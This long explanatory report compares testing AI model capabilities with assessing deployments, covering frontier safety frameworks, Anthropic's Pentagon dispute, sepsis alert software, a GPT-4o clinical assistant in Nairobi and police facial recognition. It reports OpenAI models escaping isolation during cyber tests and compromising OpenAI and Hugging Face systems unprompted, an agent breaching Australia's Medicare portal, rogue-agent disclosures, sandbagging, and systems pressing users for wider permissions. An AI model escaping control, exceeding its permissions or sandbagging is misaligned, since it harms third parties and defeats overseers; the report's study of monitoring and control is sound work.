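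OpenAI's legal document sets a lower bar for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A disaster that killed 200 people would therefore count under the legal document but not under the Preparedness Framework. The single-incident requirement still excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of wrong refusals across hundreds of councils.

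OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now argues that monitoring after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand. For this risk, OpenAI has more or less accepted the critics' claim that safety is not a property of the model.

### How the companies' frameworks score

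*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

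Low scores against nuclear industry standards are not surprising in such a young field. A comparison with the companies' own existing commitments is more telling. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest for governance, where the best existing commitments together would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance is also where companies could most easily borrow from other industries, because steps such as appointing a risk officer require no new science.

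Several weaknesses appeared in nearly all the frameworks:

- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them in a way anyone could measure.
- Plans for dealing with loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to be done.
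- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most had no executive dedicated to risk.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often qualified their most important promises, including the promise to pause, with phrases such as "may consider". This wording makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a company broke its promise.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than it has committed to. The study also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous each company is, but better evidence that regulators who rely on these documents will often find nothing definite to enforce.

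Some of the gaps reflect unsolved problems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort the difficulties into three kinds: those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it. The distinction matters because asking a company to publish an audit plan is very different from asking it to invent a reliable test for deception.

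Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem the first step in any conventional assessment, stating what the product is for and how people might misuse it. Most existing AI standards assume a system with a narrow job. What a general-purpose model can do depends partly on the instructions, tools and other software that people connect to it, so its developer can't fully specify its uses in advance. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

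### The case for testing capabilities

Despite these faults, the main reason for having thresholds still holds, because a few capabilities are dangerous almost regardless of who uses them. If 100 million people can use a model, and one in ten million of them would try to make a biological weapon given enough help, then ten people would try. However good the procedures are at the hospitals and schools that also use the model, they don't make those ten people less dangerous. Because such a weapon could kill thousands, the total harm depends almost entirely on the worst few users.

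The argument is even stronger for models with published weights, since the developer can't recall the copies and only tests done before release can affect its decision to publish them. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Testing the model also avoids the work of inspecting each deployment. Inspecting a million deployments at one working day each would occupy about 4,500 inspectors for a year, whereas a laboratory can test the model once and apply the resulting safeguards to every customer.

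Older industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that this approach fails when a first accident could be irreversible or global. Waiting to see whether deployers are careful would be reasonable for recruitment software but reckless for a model that can help start a pandemic.

This is a strong case for testing the capabilities on OpenAI's list. It gives no reason to think a model that passes the tests is safe to use in a welfare office, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it is. The case also depends on the tests measuring what they are meant to. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions, as a problem that could invalidate its results.

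### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In 2026, some of the clearest evidence that harm depends on how a model is used came from inside a laboratory, although critics of model testing usually discuss customers with poor procedures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

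OpenAI had warned in its framework in 2025 that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The testers were therefore measuring the right capability, but they misjudged the setting in which they measured it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

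Constantin reports that OpenAI then made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. That extra computing helps explain why a laboratory might leave monitoring off when it believes a model is harmless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

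The case supports both sides of the dispute. Better isolation or an early alarm might have prevented the damage, but a weaker model would have stayed where it was despite the poor isolation. The harm also happened before release, so an assessment focused on customers would have missed it.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

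OpenAI had published a description of its incident procedure only weeks before the breach. Staff were to judge how serious an event was, investigate it, and decide whether the law required a report or whether there was another reason to tell outsiders. The procedure let OpenAI decide when to make voluntary reports. A quicker report wouldn't have prevented the breach, but it would have let Australian officials check their systems in June. A capability test doesn't measure how soon a developer will tell the people affected.

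Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The number depends on how willing OpenAI is to publish as well as on how its agents behave, so a laboratory that has disclosed nothing is not necessarily safer.

### Limiting what surrounds the model

Some researchers who worry most about very capable AI also recommend controlling its surroundings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, argue that nobody yet understands well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They would therefore start with three things that people can already decide:

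- the deployment context, meaning the task and the environment in which the system will do it
- the affordances, meaning the tools and other means the system has of affecting the world
- the permissions, meaning what it may do with those tools

An agent that books hospital appointments needs permission to read a calendar and add entries to it, but not to delete patient records or send messages outside the hospital. Restricting it to the permissions it needs limits the damage if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody predicted.

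Stix and colleagues expect pressure to loosen these limits. Companies will have economic reasons to give better systems more freedom, and an advanced system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more. The limits could therefore weaken as capabilities grow, which is a good reason to keep measuring capabilities as well.

### Reviews before research, staff use and release

OpenAI has since moved some way towards assessing conditions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release, with a review before each new stage. During research, the most advanced models train without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI tests whether a model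 behaves as intended before staff use it, then monitors it closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

The changes followed another failure. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, about a month after the company announced tighter controls. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind. The company called full safety cases, as used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", so it was not promising to meet that standard soon.

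The first two stages resemble what the critics ask for. The reviewers consider a known environment, its controls and the people who can stop the system, which they can do because OpenAI is both developer and deployer. The third stage still covers every customer at once, so a bank receives the same model after the same review whether it has good procedures or none.

The company also still decides for itself whether to proceed. OpenAI has begun to let outside organisations assess its work, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

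### Lists of prohibited uses

AI laboratories address most harms below the catastrophic level mainly through usage policies, which list things that customers agree not to do. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's policies barred customers from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. A usage policy sorts uses by category, much like the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, but the company writes the policy and can change it on its own.

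A laboratory can enforce its policy by training the model to refuse certain requests. It can also scan requests with software, have staff examine the suspicious ones, and then close an account or, in rare cases, tell the police. Or it can write the ban into a contract and rely on the customer to obey. These methods differ greatly in how much of the customer's use the laboratory needs to see. Supplier and customer can disagree about them, as Anthropic and the US military did.

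### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from the later court opinion.

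In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days. The designation also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

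The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority believed the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not to punish it for its criticism.

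The September ruling allows the department to keep removing Claude. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The majority left the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks on each side, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the two exclusions were wise.

The court record describes how Anthropic enforced its terms. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and its customer had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. Even when a category such as "autonomous warfare" sounds clear in a contract, two well-informed parties may disagree about whether it covers a real case.

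### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026, just after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said at the time that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that it had kept three limits: no mass surveillance within the United States, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions like those in a social credit system. The first two limits closely resemble Anthropic's exclusions.

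OpenAI differed mainly in tying the limits to the law and to its own technical controls. Its published contract wording barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so a change in that policy could narrow the ban. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates, and that employees with security clearance would stay involved. In early March, after critics called the original text too loose, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

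### Whether a ban works when nobody can see the use

A ban can have some effect even if the supplier cannot see how a customer uses the model. Many customers keep to their contracts, and an official who knows about the ban can cite it when a superior proposes to break it. If a breach becomes public, the supplier has grounds to end the contract. But a customer determined to break the ban in secret is unlikely to be caught, especially in classified work.

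Refusals built into the model work without monitoring by the supplier, but only when the request reveals its purpose. Anthropic's two exclusions probably differ in that respect. A system that controls an armed drone would have to process sensor data and decisions to fire, so the model might detect that use. A request to summarise 10,000 messages and list the people who mention a protest looks much the same whether the senders are foreign soldiers or American students, and the model can't check their citizenship.

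Built-in refusals also alarm the customer because they work without its agreement. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department believed it had paid for. Military users have a legitimate interest in knowing that the software will not refuse during an operation, and so does the supplier in not building a surveillance system. A list of prohibited uses can reconcile these interests only if both sides trust someone to decide the doubtful cases.

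Monitoring is the most direct way to detect a breach, and OpenAI's arrangement gives the company some means of doing it. Its value depends on what the cleared employees may examine and whether they can act on what they find. It also requires the government to let a private company observe secret operations, which many officials would resist regardless of their view of the ban. An inspector general with access to the system's logs could check compliance without revealing those operations to the supplier, much as inspectors general have checked the AI records of civilian agencies. Such a check would require the contract to exclude some uses, but in January 2026 Hegseth gave instructions to write contracts that allow any lawful use.

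## Medical AI: the same task with different users and routines

A hospital's use of AI is much easier to examine than a defence department's. Hospitals record who fell ill, when treatment began and who died, and researchers can often study those records. Many hospitals also use similar software for the same task, so their results can help test the claim that harm depends on deployment. Much of this software would be high-risk under the EU AI Act's product route.

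### Sepsis alerts and alert burden

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis takes many forms and staff can easily miss it. Many US hospitals therefore run software that reads each patient's electronic record, calculates a risk score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

A lower alert threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The work of responding to alerts is called the alert burden. If most alerts are false, staff may start to ignore them, including the true ones. A patient with sepsis can therefore go untreated because the model missed the case or because nobody acted on its alert, and a test of the model shows only the first kind of failure.

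### Epic's first model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

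The model had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The model was most likely to help patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but it flagged only 183 of them.

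Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

The model also depended partly on what doctors had already noticed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, so a warning after that adds little.

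The model produced no alert for two thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and better routines on the ward could not have changed that. A hospital could have discovered the problem before buying the model by running it on its own patients without showing staff the alerts. The case therefore supports testing models, as long as the test uses local patients and a sensible definition of the disease.

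Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the same Epic model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread probably comes from researchers counting cases differently, but a hospital would have been unwise to rely on another hospital's result.

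### A better model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each health system had first tuned the model on data from its own past patients. The old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

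The new model was better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had measured 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests of the new model, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the old model flagged between 7 and 14 patients for every true case and the new model between 4 and 8.

This comparison isolates the effect of model quality unusually well because the health systems changed nothing else about how their alerts worked. One developer roughly halved the alert burden at a given sensitivity without any hospital hiring more nurses. The case fits O'Keefe's argument that a developer can sometimes fix a problem once for everybody.

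But the new model's results still depended on the hospital. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, so whether the software can help depends partly on the laboratory's routine. They also think sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with, which has more to do with the patients than with hospital routines.

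### Alerts per 1,000 patients

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS, a rival system developed at Johns Hopkins University, screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C. It flagged 31,591 visits, including 8,033 (82%) of the 9,805 with sepsis.

The table converts the results to rates per 1,000 hospital visits. It counts each visit once, however many alerts the visit produced. The figures for Epic's second version assume a threshold that catches 60% of cases, so they are approximate and may not match the settings each hospital used.

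| System and place | Visits with sepsis | Visits with an alert | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 66 | 181 | 22 | 8 |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | 21 | 67 | 17 | 4 |
| Epic version 2, Michigan | 41 | 190 | 25 | 8 |
| Epic version 2, Oregon | 64 | 150 | 38 | 4 |
| Epic version 2, Emory | 35 | 80 | 21 | 4 |
| Epic version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 50 | 11 | 5 |

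Staff at Johns Hopkins had to answer half as many TREWS alerts for each true case as Epic's first model would have required in Michigan, and TREWS caught a far larger share of the cases. A doctor or other senior clinician recorded a judgement on 89% of TREWS alerts, and on 73% within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system that used Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

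The comparison can't separate the effect of the deployment from the effect of the model. Before Johns Hopkins switched TREWS on, educators explained it to the staff, and each hospital set its own threshold and tried the alerts with a small group. But TREWS is also a different model, with different training data and a different definition of sepsis, and it ran in different hospitals. Staff may have answered its alerts mainly because more of them were correct. The commentary says the contrast "cannot be reduced to a single cause", but describes the early involvement of nurses and doctors in the design as a major one.

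The table also understates the burden on a busy ward, where the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted each of these scores separately and found that staff would have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

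### Who receives the alert

Differences among the staff who used TREWS are better evidence about deployment, because the model's parameters were the same at all five hospitals. When a patient had sepsis, emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to evaluate the alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently dealt with another TREWS alert were also more likely to do so. Clinicians who had received many alerts over the previous day were less likely to respond promptly, and staff on evening and night shifts dismissed more alerts on patients who did have sepsis.

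When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first order for antibiotics came almost two hours sooner than when staff dismissed or never judged the alert. Confirming the alert may not have caused this difference, because staff more often dismissed alerts on patients who lacked the typical symptoms, and such patients might have waited longer for antibiotics anyway.

A third system, COMPOSER, has some of the best evidence on deaths. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego, before and after the alerts began. Of the patients treated after the alerts began, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (plausible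 range 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives in five months.

The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, and the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from the researchers' prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The model may have worked less well at the other, but chance could also explain the difference. Boussina and colleagues didn't examine the patients who received an alert without having sepsis, some of whom may have taken antibiotics they didn't need.

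San Diego sent the alerts to nurses, since an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only after opening the right patient's record. Nurses open records more often and could decide whether to call the doctor. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. In over half the cases, the nurse said they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The low number of alerts probably helped, and COMPOSER helped keep alerts infrequent by marking unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm.

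Boussina and colleagues mention that an earlier study of TREWS also found fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed the alert. Neither study was randomised. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured how the alerts affected care or patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

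### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The sepsis systems make one prediction, whereas a language model can comment on almost anything in a patient's notes. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has done a large-scale test of a language model. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship, and then treat people of all ages, often without a specialist to consult.

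Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red one is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. Following advice in a yellow box, she checked his heart and heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect.

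*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Independent doctors then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

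In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. Penda phoned patients eight days later, and their reports showed no clear benefit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

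### What coaching did to unresolved warnings

Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning still unresolved, which it called "left in red". At the start, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. In other words, clinicians who could see the warnings left about as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings and found that they were generally good, so they set out to change how people used them:

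- A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and coached the others.
- Penda told each clinician their own rate of unresolved warnings and how it compared with their peers'.
- Clinicians learned to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had already collected the medicine.
- Engineers fixed a delay that had made the warnings arrive too late, bringing the average response to under three seconds.

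The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. For most kinds of error, the tool's benefit grew as well:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once coaching had begun |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that the same model can do much more good in one deployment than in another. The clinics, the staff and the model stayed the same, and there was a comparison group throughout. However, Penda didn't randomise the coaching, and it changed the staff's habits, the speed of the software and the wording of the model's instructions at around the same time. Clinicians were also gaining experience. The first-month estimates for diagnosis and treatment are so imprecise that their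 ranges overlap with the later ones. Penda could have isolated the effect of the coaching by giving every clinic the finished tool and coaching the staff at only half of them.

Another weakness is that doctors graded the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who knows that managers are counting unresolved warnings might add a sentence to satisfy the software without treating the patient any differently. Korom and colleagues found a larger apparent benefit when language models graded the notes, and suggest this may be because the clinicians had been writing for a language model. The doctors who graded the notes also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

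An infant died after coming to a clinic during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the warnings were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not recording whether staff acknowledged them. The reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented the death.

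An earlier safety audit had not revealed this failure. Penda had reviewed 100 responses from a previous version of the tool and found none unsafe, and the later study likewise found no case in which the advice actively caused harm. Penda also learned from the audit that clinicians often ignored good suggestions, so it redesigned the tool. But it discovered the delay only by sending people to watch clinicians at work after the launch.

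### The randomised trial

Better notes don't necessarily make patients healthier, so a larger team tested the tool again and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as symptoms that had not gone away. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Between April and July 2025, the team enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o.

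Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

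Medical researchers often face this trade-off. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes easily traced to the software tend to matter less to patients, while many other things affect the outcomes that matter most, such as death. The trial did find improvement in the measures closest to the software, with an expert panel more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

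The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and how clinicians responded to them, and it found fault with the responses more often than with the advice. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was not justified in 716 cases.

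The trial added no incentives for using the tool because it was meant to reflect ordinary practice. The 2025 study found no clear benefit to patients even with coaching, and the two studies measured different outcomes, so the evidence doesn't show that more coaching would have produced healthier patients. Because the trial compared having the tool with not having it, it measures the combined effect of the model and the routines, not how much either contributed to a disappointing result.

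### When clinicians follow bad advice

Getting staff to act on warnings helps only when the warnings are right. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The assistant's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it included an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits, most often the wrong medicine. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those visits. Follow-up found that no patient had suffered as a result.

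An assessor who lists "a clinician reviews all output" as a safeguard assumes that clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Clinicians in these clinics accepted harmful advice more often than not, and those in the Penda trial often failed to act properly on good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports similarly mixed results among doctors, who did better with a model's help but also relied on it when they should not have.

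Coaching could make this worse if managers rank staff by unresolved warnings, because staff would then have a reason to obey every warning, including the wrong ones. Penda's measure would work better if it also counted the times a clinician rightly overruled the software.

### Whether better models will close the gap

One could object that GPT-4o is an old model and that these problems will disappear as models improve. Epic's second version supports this objection, since it beat the first at every hospital with no change in routine. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer models to do better and describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. More accurate warnings might even improve how staff respond, because people who see fewer false alarms have less reason to ignore the next warning.

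How much a better model can help depends on where the failures are. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings, of which 90 are correct, and staff act on 60% of them whether they are correct or not. The tool then leads to 54 useful corrections. A better model with 99 correct warnings would raise that to about 59. Getting staff to act on 80% of the original warnings would raise it to 72, though they would also follow 8 wrong warnings instead of 6. For Epic's first model, improving the model would help more than coaching staff, because staff can't respond to alerts the model fails to give.

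Newer evidence suggests that medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system on real patient records from Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged every patient in the sample who had a problem with their medication, but identified all the problems and the right responses for only 46.9% of patients. Most failures came from misjudging the context, such as applying standard guidelines without allowing for the individual patient or misunderstanding how the health service works in practice.

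A more capable model might well get better at this, particularly if a hospital gives it fuller records and a description of local procedures. Penda gave GPT-4o similar information about Kenyan guidelines and the tests its clinics could perform. But somebody at each clinic has to supply that information and keep it up to date, so part of the improvement would still depend on the deployment.

The most capable model may also be the wrong one for a busy clinic. Penda valued speed over the extra ability of models that reason for longer, because advice is useless if it arrives after the patient has left the room. Newer models may be both fast and capable, but a benchmark with no time limit wouldn't show whether they are.

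Poor test results need the same caution as good ones. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) is about how consumer health AI handles triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Its title indicates that a test's format affects how often a model appears to fail. Some of the gap between models and safe practice may therefore come from the tests.

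A more radical answer is to give the AI a larger role. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, suggested to Michigan Public that AI could draft the clinician's notes or even deal with patients directly, which might help more people get care. If AI dealt with patients directly, no clinician could ignore a good warning or stop a bad one. The outcome would depend more on the model, but also on whether patients described their symptoms fully and followed the advice.

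Mateen is working to bring AI Consult to other countries, where the two Penda studies suggest it could be more or less effective than at Penda. Agweyu and colleagues think clinics with lower standards might benefit more, because Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. Korom and colleagues describe Penda as a particularly strong setting for digital tools, with its own technical staff and a team that could coach clinicians for weeks. The clinics with the most room for improvement are probably the least likely to have such a team.

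<!-- Note for the editor: the Oxford chatbot experiment (Bean and co-authors) is left out. The researcher's note says the paper was refused as "not to be used", and it is unclear whether that also covers second-hand accounts of the study. If it does not, the experiment can be added before "Whether better models will close the gap". -->

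## Police facial recognition: thresholds and corroboration rules

Police use facial recognition to identify a person in a photograph or to find a wanted person in a crowd, and much of the public argument is about which uses to allow. In the best-documented failures, officers trusted an incorrect match, the opposite of the problem at Penda, where clinicians often ignored correct warnings.

### Good uses and bad uses

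People usually cite finding a missing child as a good use of facial recognition and mass surveillance as a bad one. A British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, mentions searches for missing or vulnerable people and the identification of the dead. The EU AI Act bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people.

Searching for a missing child and searching for a political dissident are technically almost the same. A camera system used to find the child in a railway station has to scan every passing face, and it would find the dissident just as easily if someone loaded a different photograph. An officer can change the watchlist in minutes.

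The split also leaves out a lot of ordinary police work. Few people object to a detective using facial recognition to identify a shoplifter from a picture, yet innocent people have gone to jail after searches like this. Whether that happens depends on the software's settings and on what officers must do before an arrest, and a list of uses includes neither.

### How a search works

Searches made after a crime are called retrospective. In Britain, police run about 25,000 of them a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describe the main steps:

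1. An officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a shop's camera.
2. The software compares the probe with every image in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It discards every image that scores below the match threshold.
4. The remaining images form a candidate list, with the highest score first.
5. A trained operator looks at the candidates and decides whether one of them is the person in the probe.
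6. An investigating officer receives the match as a lead, which is a reason to look into someone and does not count as evidence.
7. The officer looks for other evidence and, if there is enough, makes an arrest.

Facial recognition software may miss a person who is in the database. If the person isn't in the database, every candidate it returns is wrong, however high the score, and the officer usually doesn't know whether the person is there. Raising the score threshold removes false candidates but also some true ones. With no threshold, a search nearly always returns somebody.

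Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

### Why a bigger database produces more false matches

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has also tested NeoFace, a product for live recognition. Computer Weekly reports that at one setting NeoFace would falsely match 1 passer-by in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 images, and 1 in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. Both figures imply the same error rate, one false match in every 60 million comparisons. The rest is multiplication:

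expected false matches per search = images in the database × false-match rate per comparison

The table applies that rate to larger databases, assuming that the person in the probe is never in them.

| Images in database | Expected false matches per search | Expected false matches in 25,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | about 420 |
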